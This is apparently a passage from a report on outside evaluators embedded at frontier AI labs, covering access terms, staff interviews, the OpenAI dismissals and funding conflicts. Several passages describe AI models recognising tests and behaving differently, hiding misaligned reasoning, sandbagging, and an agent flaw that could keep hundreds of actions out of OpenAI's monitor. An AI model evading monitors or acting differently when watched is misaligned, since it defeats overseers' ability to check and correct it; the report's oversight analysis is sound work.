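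Apollo sells evaluations of this kind, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the experiments support the central point. It is less certain how much white-box access would help outsiders. Most of the evidence comes from developers studying their own models and from research on models with public weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. A probe for whether a model suspects a test can give a false positive when a prompt is merely unusual, and steering may cause misbehavior simply by damaging the model. To check for such damage, evaluators would need to compare the result of steering with that of an equally large but irrelevant change to the activations.

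### Anthropic's tiers and the limits on METR

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's four conditions for outside evaluation of the most advanced models. Evaluators need expertise, including the ability to notice when an evaluation has failed. They also need financial and operational independence, freedom to publish, and enough access. For Anthropic, enough access includes the models, how it trained them and how its safeguards work. Anthropic offers this access in three tiers.

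| Tier | Access | Does publication need approval? | Evaluator | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | What a narrowly scoped investigation needs | Yes | SecureBio | CNA; UA.News |
| Second | More information than the first tier | No, but Anthropic can require limited redactions | None named | CNA; Infobae |
| Third | Employee-like access | No, but Anthropic can require limited redactions | METR | CNA; Infobae |

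The first tier does not meet Anthropic's own condition on freedom to publish. Anthropic describes every partnership except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Faculty presumably belongs in one of the lower two tiers.

METR's six staff have Anthropic laptops and desks, and they can use internal tools without having to request each document. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the network's design, as distinct from its trained weights). Two Reuters stories that CNA carried describe these exceptions differently. The longer one says METR can't access any of the three, while the shorter one says Anthropic can redact them from METR's reports. The difference matters because evaluators can use information that they can't publish. Infobae, which quotes more of Anthropic's announcement, describes the three categories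 as exceptions to what employees may share, so METR probably can't see them at all.

Without access to customer data, METR can study how models behave when Anthropic's own staff use them, but cannot check for itself how they behave with the public. This matters because models can behave differently when they recognize a test, and customers' conversations are the largest body of evidence about how they behave outside one. Anthropic could partly make up for this by running METR's searches on the data and sharing only the totals.

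The exclusion for legal privilege is worded more narrowly, but it may apply when evaluators most need information. After a serious incident, a company's lawyers may direct the internal investigation, which could make the frankest account of what went wrong privileged. An agreement could require the company to give evaluators the underlying facts, such as logs and dates, even if it withholds its lawyers' advice.

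Architecture is the hardest of the three to separate from safety. For instance, a model's design partly determines whether it reasons in readable text. White-box methods can also reveal architecture as a side effect. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators may be able to work out a model's internal dimensions from just the probabilities it assigns to words. If Anthropic applies the exclusion strictly, METR may not be able to use some methods that would help it detect evaluation awareness. A source who knew about past evaluations told Reuters that disputes arise because information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, CNA reports.

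### What OpenAI gives its assessors

OpenAI bases access on what each evaluation needs. Quoted by ITPro, the company says it provides "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. They cover much of the checklist, but no single assessor gets all of them.

Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, and the results of reinforcement learning runs, along with the available reasoning and rewards. It can also send prompts to intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News. This access provides strong evidence about whether training rewarded subversion. OpenAI will give METR checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records, all from the selected run. Transluce gets selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and results, and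 documents from its safety cases.

None of these three descriptions mentions activations or steering. Of the four assessors, only Goodfire is publicly described as analysing a model's internals, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The access described for Apollo therefore seems to fall short of what Apollo recommended in May. With that access, Apollo could still show that training rewarded subversion, but it would find it harder to rule out that a model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

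OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't easily check which reason applied to a document it has never seen. A log of every refused request, with the reason and a short description of what OpenAI withheld, would at least let Apollo and its readers look for patterns in the refusals.

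Assessors also have no access to Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Formal documents usually record what people decided, but messages may also record who was worried beforehand, what they tried and when they first noticed a problem. Evaluators who can search the messages can find files and incidents that nobody thought to mention. Thezvi reports that three former OpenAI safety researchers said publicly that the overall arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. OpenAI has a legitimate concern about sharing messages, since they contain personal matters and business unrelated to safety, but it could open the channels where staff discuss training, monitoring and incidents and keep the others closed.

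### The terms measured against the September pledges

METR's arrangement at Anthropic meets most of what Amodei promised. The main doubt is whether it lets evaluators fully examine training, which he wanted them to study along with finished models. Anthropic's own definition of sufficient access includes training, but excluding architecture hides part of it from evaluators, and the tools its risk assessment teams use may not include everything needed to study a training run.

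Altman's pledge remains unfulfilled at OpenAI, where thezvi called the access "nothing like employee level". In a few areas, though, evaluators may see more than an ordinary employee does, because many employees probably never see the rewards and reasoning records of a major training run. Such access may be enough for the narrow question an assessor has agreed to answer, but it does not fulfil a promise of general access.

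### Why the labs want limits

The companies' main worry is that evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors. A training method can be very valuable, and an evaluator can pass it on without copying a file. Charnock and colleagues note that people who review several AI companies could transfer what they have learned without meaning to. Companies already accept the risk that employees will leave for rivals, but an evaluation organisation may work for two rivals at once.

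Security is a separate concern. Evaluators who test a model's safety filters learn how to get past them, and a leak would give that knowledge to attackers. A dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to do harm, such as planning a cyberattack. Even honest evaluators may have weaker security than a large company. METR's *Updates* describe two incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case.

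*How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes some of METR's precautions, including six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts information to certain people within METR. METR says its researchers can read transcripts only from models they are authorised to see, and most of its services accept logins only from approved devices. These measures make it hard to argue that a company can't keep evidence safe if it shares it, though they don't eliminate the risk.

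Customer data is the easiest data to justify withholding, because customers have not agreed to let evaluators read their conversations. Companies also need staff to set up accounts, supervise visitors and answer questions, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate this work, and think companies can probably manage both it and the security risks. Their argument is strongest for test results and monitoring records, which evaluators can use without learning how to build a competing model.

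### What protective measures cost the evaluation

The strictest security measures with a known result were those used in METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August. Both evaluators had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They found vulnerabilities, including one that an agent could have used to keep hundreds of its actions out of the monitoring system. Evaluators can therefore do useful work under tight physical security, at least when they have broad access once inside.

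Evaluators who cannot take a device home can work only when the building and an escort are available, which matters when time is short, as in one exercise that had only 16 weekdays. They may also be unable to use their own software. An escort learns which files interest them, and employees may be less candid with a colleague nearby. The company could choose an escort from its security team who has no role in the work under evaluation, and let evaluators discuss their findings without the escort present.

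Companies can also control access through software by issuing temporary accounts, opening only the files that an evaluator's task requires, and logging everything the evaluator does. Narrow permissions make a large leak less likely, but they also stop evaluators from following unexpected leads, and being able to follow them is one of the main reasons to put evaluators inside the company. Managers who read the logs could work out a finding before the evaluators report it and prepare a response. However, a complete log could protect evaluators against a false accusation of leaking. One compromise is for the security team to keep the logs and open them only when it suspects a breach.

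For white-box work, a company can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run analyses through an interface. Evaluators can then see the model's activations without being able to copy the model. But they can run only the analyses the interface supports, and they have to trust that the company has connected it to the right model. Secure computing environments could provide technical proof that it is the right model. Charnock and colleagues say the tools are still inefficient for very large computations and awkward to operate.

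A stricter measure is to bar evaluators from working at two labs at once. This would directly address the fear, reported by CNA, that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. If the bar applied to whole organisations, METR would have to stop working with either Anthropic or OpenAI, and few other groups could replace it. One organisation also couldn't compare several companies by the same methods, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

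Applying the bar only to individuals would be much less restrictive, since METR could send a different team to each lab. The teams would still need permission to share general lessons about methods and warning signs. Otherwise, if a team at one company discovered a new way for models to evade monitoring, it could not tell its colleagues at another to look for it.

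## Interviewing staff and protecting those who speak

Evaluators can read only what someone wrote down, and they can request only records they know about. Employees help with both problems. An engineer who worked on a training run may remember an odd result that nobody followed up, or know that her team stopped trusting a certain test months ago. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. In July, METR included staff interviews in its list of what independent researchers would need to explain an incident like the Hugging Face attack, according to The Decoder.

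Interviews can also reveal that people who work on safety disagree with the single position in their company's risk report. While still at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni wrote publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did. Most employees are less outspoken, but some will privately tell an evaluator things they would never post. The evaluator can then ask whoever wrote the safety case how they answered the objection.

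### Written assurances and how to check them

Some facts about a model are hard for outsiders to check, so evaluators ask the company to confirm them in writing. METR did this for its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, with what it called an assurance checklist. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote that METR had redacted some details and specific language about the checklist from its public report, but that no redaction affected the report's conclusions.

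METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces in full a similar checklist that METR sent to Anthropic. In it, METR asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that it had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, that no checkpoint had deliberately done badly on a test, and that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. METR's conclusions depended on such points. For example, a model that has learned not to write down bad intentions will have an innocent-looking chain of thought even if it has them.

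In one of its answers, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. The person filling in a checklist may not know what another team did during training.

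METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's written answers, so that it could compare their beliefs with those answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and let METR contact them and other employees privately to arrange one-to-one conversations. By the time the review came out, METR had conducted only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

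A single interview is a weak check. Suppose one in 20 of the relevant employees knows that an official answer is wrong. One interview with a randomly chosen employee has a 5% chance of reaching such a person, and ten interviews have a 40% chance. The one correction on record came from a follow-up question to the company, so it is better evidence for persistent questioning than for interviews. METR's idea of asking Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist is also good, because anyone who knew better could then object. Evaluators who use both methods should hold the interviews first, since staff who have read the official answers may repeat them.

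Companies still provide written assurances. For METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to key claims in an earlier questionnaire (METR, 2026). OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

### Whom evaluators may talk to

Anthropic has the more open policy, since its staff may share almost everything with METR's team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. This allows casual conversations in which people mention things they would not think to put in a formal answer. But encouraging staff to talk does not by itself protect them, and an employee who is unsure whether a detail counts as model architecture, which is off limits, may say nothing.

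The day before Anthropic announced these terms, METR proposed that AI developers allow private staff interviews, NDTV reports. Employees may want privacy to criticise a manager's decision or admit a mistake, but it is hard to guarantee inside a company. METR's team uses Anthropic laptops, so administrators may be able to see who has written to it, and meeting room bookings can reveal just as much. Evaluators should agree on a way for staff to reach them outside the company's systems.

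OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News. If someone not on the approved list approaches the assessors, they must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Employees on an approved list know they have permission to talk, and OpenAI can make sure they have time for it. But the rule for everyone else is a serious flaw, because the employees most likely to approach an assessor unasked are those with a concern that their managers have not dealt with. OpenAI will learn of their approach before the assessor hears the concern. A company could keep its list for arranged interviews and still let anyone contact the assessors in confidence.

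Von Arx thought that only two of OpenAI's four assessors could really talk to employees. That matches the engagement descriptions that thezvi quotes, which list access to "researchers who can provide context" for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR or Goodfire. However, OpenAI said in its general announcement that it provides discussions with researchers and engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR may therefore get interviews too, but it would be safer to have them in the agreement.

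### From a conversation to a published finding

At OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what an employee says in conversation on that person's word alone. It must either confirm the information independently or obtain an attestation, a formal statement by OpenAI that the information is true. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that colleagues switched off monitoring of an unreleased model for nine days because it was slowing their work. One of the claims Apollo is testing is that no model has attempted subversion during internal use. If the engineer is right, the lack of alerts during those nine days is not evidence for that claim.

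Apollo would start with the monitoring records. If they contain a nine-day gap, Apollo can report the gap as its own finding, subject to OpenAI's right to request redactions. But the records may not show why the gap occurred, so the engineer's explanation needs separate evidence or attestation.

If the records are missing or unclear, Apollo would ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI confirms the whole account, Apollo can publish it and attribute it to the company. If OpenAI offers a milder statement, such as that monitoring had "reduced coverage" that month, Apollo would have to decide whether this wording would mislead readers. If so, it would treat the request as declined.

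If OpenAI declines, Apollo cannot report the nine days. It can report that it asked for an attestation about monitoring, didn't get one, and therefore cannot confirm the claim about internal use. Readers would learn that something is unresolved, but not that monitoring had stopped. It is unclear how precisely Apollo could describe the statement OpenAI refused to make, and the terms thezvi quotes set no deadline for a reply. An agreement should settle both points, for instance by counting two weeks of silence as a refusal.

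There is a reasonable case for this rule. Employees misremember things, and some know only part of what happened, so a company shouldn't have every rumour about it published. An attestation is also firmer evidence than an anonymous remark, because the company has put its name to it. The rule works best for facts that leave traces in records, and badly for things that exist only in people's memories, such as a manager telling a team to ignore a warning. Evaluators depend on interviews most to learn about these unrecorded events.

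The request can also expose the person who spoke. If only four people knew that the monitoring was off, OpenAI could easily guess who had told Apollo. Apollo could reduce this risk by searching the records first, or by including the request in a long list of routine ones about every monitoring system.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, before any of these rules were public, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on it.

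OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. According to thezvi, the Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a longer statement on 9 October, OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the full statement.

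The researchers believe that the stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post carried by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He thinks the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he was being accused of leaking intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three wrote in a published letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the Associated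 Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The two accounts partly agree. OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers over their handling of information, and Korbak and Balesni both say the company complained about their contact with outside organisations. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed them for it if they had not also been critics. Outsiders cannot settle either question without knowing what the three shared and what the policy allowed. OpenAI's denial that it punishes people for raising concerns could be true even if it dismissed the researchers over conversations with evaluators.

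Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign an agreement with METR in November, though its scope is narrow. Korbak wrote that the new arrangements made Altman's promise of employee-like access look like "an awkward overpromise", according to a copy of NPR's report on HeadTopics. The public explanation of the dismissals was little clearer by late November, when thezvi could describe the alleged misconduct only as some form of inappropriate sharing with an outside safety collaboration.

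### Are other employees afraid to talk?

According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to him and to third parties. OpenAI disputed his description. His evidence is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but employees who are afraid to speak are unlikely to confirm his account publicly. thezvi noticed that current OpenAI staff had not commented on the dismissals. Their silence fits Balesni's account but would also be normal at a company that keeps personnel matters private.

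Some staff at AI companies also appear to have been willing to speak up. Wang wrote before her dismissal that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading labs. But signing a petition with more than a thousand others is much safer than telling an evaluator about a failure that only a few people know about.

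Some deterrent effect is likely even if OpenAI was entirely justified. An employee who knows that a colleague lost his job over contact with METR, but not what he did wrong, cannot tell which conversations are safe. Korbak's position makes this worse because OpenAI had chosen him to deal with METR, so being on an approved list may reassure people less than it should. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The November list clarifies whom Apollo may approach, but employees also need to know what they may say.

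OpenAI's history adds to the suspicion. In April 2024, the company reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the leak allegation was a pretext and that he had taken security concerns to the board. Employees had no way to share information confidentially with the investigation that preceded Altman's return to the board that year, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

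Evaluators can ask a company whether anyone has used its whistleblowing channels. When METR asked Anthropic this in 2025, Anthropic replied, according to METR, that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage. The question is worth asking, but a lack of reports can mean either that staff saw no problem or that they didn't trust the channel.

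### What protects an employee who speaks

US whistleblower law offers little protection to staff who speak to outside evaluators. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, unless the real reason is illegal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, forbids retaliation against certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or certain colleagues with authority to deal with the problem, but not reports to outside evaluators. Federal trade secrets law has a similar gap, since its immunity covers confidential disclosures to government officials and lawyers to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

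An employee who takes a serious concern to the evaluator would be safer also making a protected report. But that report would not make the conversation lawful if it broke a confidentiality agreement. Much of what evaluators want to know, such as which tests staff distrust, is also too ordinary to count as whistleblowing.

Contracts have to fill the gap, but the published accounts of the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI describe no promise to protect staff who speak to evaluators. A good clause would state that answering an evaluator's questions within the agreed scope does not breach confidentiality, and would forbid any penalty for doing so, including dismissal and loss of equity. The prospect of losing equity can keep even former employees quiet. Transformer reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up his equity to be free to criticise the company.

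The company should make this promise directly to its employees, because they are not parties to its contract with the evaluators and may be unable to enforce it. It could also agree to give written reasons to anyone it dismisses within a year of speaking to an evaluator, and to let an independent reviewer assess the decision. The reviewer could examine evidence that the company cannot publish. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI, the reviewer could at least establish what the employee had shared and whether a written rule prohibited sharing it.

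## Paying for the work and handling conflicts of interest

Evaluators may have their own reasons to keep quiet, most obviously money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that real third-party evaluation needs "true independence financially and otherwise". He said that refusing a fee is only part of this, because an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report may stop getting work. Evaluators are also much smaller than the leading labs, which have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

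### Five ways to pay an evaluator

Funding for embedded evaluators can come from the lab under evaluation, donors, a pool that several labs pay into, or government. A lab can also supply computing credits while the evaluator pays salaries with money from elsewhere. The table shows how each funding source could influence what evaluators study, how they word their findings and whether their work continues.

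| Who pays | Choice of topic | Tone | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | The lab pays for the questions it wants answered | Evaluators may soften criticism of a client | The lab can end the contract after a bad report |
| Donors | Donors favour the risks that worry them most | Evaluators may stress dangers that their donors already fear | Depends on the donors' continued interest and wealth |
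| The lab, in computing credits only | Evaluators study what the credits let them run | Less pressure, since no salary depends on the lab | The lab can withdraw the credits |
| A shared pool | Whoever runs the pool sets the priorities | Little reason to please any one lab, but some reason to please the pool's board | A large contributor can threaten to leave a voluntary pool |
| Government | Officials set the priorities | Evaluators may avoid embarrassing the government | Depends on budgets and elections |

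Money can influence a report without anyone lying. Suppose evaluators find that a model hid its mistakes in 3 of 200 long tasks. They could accurately write that it did so "in rare cases" or "repeatedly". Financial ties are most likely to affect choices like this one, so evaluators should always give the count alongside such descriptions.

Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a policy nonprofit that wants government to license evaluators. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. Licensing would not remove this incentive if the labs still paid, though an evaluator that approved everything would risk losing its licence. Government funding would remove it but would expose evaluators to political pressure. President Trump has praised AI companies for their "self-policing" and shown little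 interest in slowing the industry down. An administration with that outlook could cut the budget of an evaluator whose findings supported stricter rules.

### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work and justifies this by its "importance and urgency", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In the same announcement, Anthropic admitted that other funding methods would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. It thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, as it had already proposed in its Advanced AI Framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

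Speed is the best argument for paying directly. No pool exists yet, and a company that waited for one would spend months or years without the evaluators it had promised. But direct payment still gives Anthropic the power to end the work. The Tribune reports that the partnership is not exclusive, so Accenture can also evaluate other developers, and having other clients would make it less dependent on Anthropic. Anthropic can also bring in other evaluators, which would increase Accenture's dependence by making it easier to replace.

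A contract can reduce this power. Anthropic could pay a fixed fee in advance for two or three years, give up the right to cancel over a finding, and publish the amount. If Anthropic dropped Accenture at the end of the term, readers would at least see the decision and could compare it with the last report.

#### What the $1 billion pledges cover

Many accounts of the partnership mention $1 billion from each company, but the two companies describe the money differently. Anthropic wrote, after a passage about independent evaluation and red-teaming, that each expects to invest at least that much over five years in "building capacity in this area". Accenture described the same sum as an investment "in AI safety", which could cover much more than evaluating Claude, including research, staff training and security products.

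Neither announcement specifies how much of the money is for evaluation, and Anthropic did not say that its billion would go to Accenture. The pledge is also weaker than a contract, because Accenture's press release lists "expects" among the words that mark forward-looking statements and includes a warning that such statements are not promises that the company will meet its targets.

Spread evenly, $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year. Even a quarter of that would be a very large sum for this field if it were spent on evaluators. The full $200 million is about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue in its 2025 financial year, which was about $70 billion. Accenture may also see its share as the cost of entering a new market, since it hopes to speed up the development of embedded evaluation.

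#### The joint business group

Accenture could easily survive the loss of Anthropic's evaluation fees, but it has a much larger interest in Claude's success. In December 2025, the companies announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a dedicated practice to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, roughly 4% of Accenture's workforce. The companies also planned a joint product to help technology chiefs adopt AI in software development, products for banks, hospitals and governments, and a jointly funded centre for designing new ones.

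Money therefore flows in both directions. Accenture sells services built on Claude and is also a major customer. Anthropic called providing its coding tool to tens of thousands of Accenture developers its largest deployment ever. If Faculty reported that Claude deceived its users, Accenture's sales teams would have to explain the report to their own clients. On the day Anthropic announced the arrangement, more than 100 AI researchers signed the open letter, which rules out other significant commercial business with the lab. The arrangement seems to breach that condition.

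Accenture also has reason to be honest, because many of its roughly 9,000 clients would blame it if it vouched for a model that then caused serious harm. Faculty has tested models for leading labs, and nobody has shown that commercial interests changed any of its findings. But a reader of a favourable report could not tell whether commercial interests had influenced it.

One common remedy is to separate the evaluators from the sales staff, so that nobody who assesses Claude earns more when Accenture sells it. Complete separation would be hard because Marc Warner is both chief executive of Faculty and chief technology officer of Accenture. Anthropic could instead have an evaluator that doesn't sell Claude repeat a sample of Faculty's tests. METR already works inside Anthropic and could do this if the two agreements let the teams share their methods and data.

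### Donations to METR

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, including its reviews of companies' risk reports and its tests of new models. Tom's Guide notes that METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and CNBC reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Why donate?* states that it also cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Without this rule, lab employees who had become rich from their shares could fund evaluations of their own employer.

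Donors have given METR much more money as interest in its work has grown. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. CNBC reported this alongside the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported to the US tax authorities for 2024. Donors may pay the commitments over several years, while the 2024 figure is the total METR recorded for one year, so the two figures don't show that METR's income grew fivefold.

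METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) announced that about $17 million of a $38 million joint award with the research organisation RAND would support METR's work. That share was larger than all the contributions METR reported for 2024, so at least part of it must belong to other years. If donors paid the $71 million evenly over three years, METR would receive about $24 million a year from it, or 1.7 times the 2024 figure. The real schedule could be faster or slower, and METR may raise more in the meantime.

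Donors can influence an evaluator too. The 2024 award was for tests that monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities, so it steered METR and RAND towards that subject, even if they would have chosen it anyway. Smaller gifts give donors less influence, because those made through METR's main donation platform arrive in batches and without restrictions. People who donate because they fear AI catastrophe may be more pleased by an alarming result than a reassuring one. This pressure is the opposite of the one lab funding creates, and METR can best counter it by publishing reassuring results as prominently as worrying ones.

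David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Both could be right, since the rule on METR's donation page mentions only employees, and someone can own part of Anthropic without working there. A list of METR's large donors that shows which of them hold shares in a lab would let readers judge how serious the problem is.

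### Free computing and model access

METR refuses payment from labs, but it says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, among others, have given it access to models and free tokens (the units of text by which companies charge for using a model). This is a smaller problem than a fee, because METR can't pay its staff with tokens. But METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a lab that withdrew them could disrupt work unrelated to that lab.

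Running a model on a task 30,000 times to look for a rare failure would cost $30,000 if each attempt used 100,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10. An evaluator with donors could pay for that itself and avoid a financial tie to the lab. Retraining a large model without part of its data could cost far more, and outsiders cannot buy access to an unreleased model. Evaluators therefore need the lab's help most for experiments that would explain why a model misbehaved.

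Transluce has a similar arrangement at OpenAI. Neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment for the six-week pilot, but Transluce says OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a temporary workspace. It is reasonable for OpenAI to bear these costs, since evaluators have to work on its machines anyway. But OpenAI could allow enough computing for routine tests and too little for an experiment likely to embarrass it. To prevent this, the two sides could agree on a computing budget before the work starts and let the evaluators spend it as they choose. They could also publish the budget's value at market prices.

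### Apollo, Goodfire and the bid from OpenAI

Apollo Research sells evaluations, so the labs it judges are also its potential customers. The terms of its OpenAI pilot that thezvi quotes cover access, interviews and publication, and say that OpenAI will supply tools and computing, but they don't mention a fee. It matters whether OpenAI pays one and what share of Apollo's income comes from OpenAI, because Apollo could easily do without a fee that made up 5% of its income but might have to dismiss staff if it lost one that made up half.

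Goodfire has the most complicated ties of the four. It is a startup whose investors expect a return. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to the text of Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose headline gives a lower figure. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, its first direct investment in another startup. OpenAI has therefore given deep access to its training runs to a company that one of its main rivals partly owns. The stake was small, but both OpenAI and the public should know about ties like this.

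OpenAI then tried to buy Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand why its models had caused security breaches. A senior OpenAI executive proposed either buying the company for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or forming some other commercial partnership. IT之家's Chinese summary of the report, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, adds that Goodfire's managers turned the offer down because they thought the company might be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

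This history makes it hard to regard Goodfire as a disinterested judge of OpenAI. Its investors could gain billions if OpenAI returned with a better offer, and its business plan depends on selling to labs like OpenAI. But Goodfire has just refused $5 billion, so it is not desperate for OpenAI's approval. The conflict also matters less for Goodfire's current work, because the main users of its findings will be OpenAI's researchers, who have good reason to want accurate ones. It would matter much more if OpenAI cited Goodfire's work as independent evidence that its models were safe.

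The table lists the financial and other ties of five evaluators. "Not stated" means the sources in the last column do not give the information.

| Evaluator | Does the lab pay for the evaluation? | Other money | Other ties | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No | Donors, with about $71 million committed in six months | Free model access and tokens; alleged links to Anthropic's investors and staff | METR; The Straits Times |
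| Faculty | Yes, Anthropic pays; amount not stated | Its parent company, Accenture | Accenture sells services built on Claude | The Tribune; Anthropic |
| Transluce | No | Not stated | OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | Transluce |
| Apollo Research | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI provides tools and computing | thezvi |
| Goodfire | Not stated | $150 million from investors in February 2026 | Anthropic's stake; OpenAI's interest in buying the company | Silicon Valley Daily; IT之家 |

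### The lab's choice of evaluator

An evaluator that takes no money from a lab still depends on the lab for access. If it publishes a harsh report, it can lose that access, and with it the work that attracts its donors and staff. METR's financial independence from Anthropic therefore reduces its conflict of interest but does not remove it.

Labs can also influence the field without punishing anyone, by repeatedly choosing organisations that are easy to work with. Those organisations would gain experience and a reputation for expertise, while harsher critics would seem unqualified because they had never worked inside a lab. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of entities should not control oversight, The Straits Times reports. Having more evaluators would make it easier to replace one that had grown too close to a lab, but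 it would also give labs more opportunity to choose a lenient one.

Long agreements help with this problem. If Anthropic had promised METR access for three years, METR could publish a critical report in the first year without fearing that it would lose access the next. A lab could also let an outside body pick the evaluator from a list of qualified organisations, and keep only the right to object to a particular person on security grounds.

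### Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods

Researchers often move between labs and evaluators because both need the same rare skills. During the talks with Goodfire, Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Former employees can make good evaluators because they know how a lab works and where its records are likely to be incomplete, but they may also have friends there or own shares in it.

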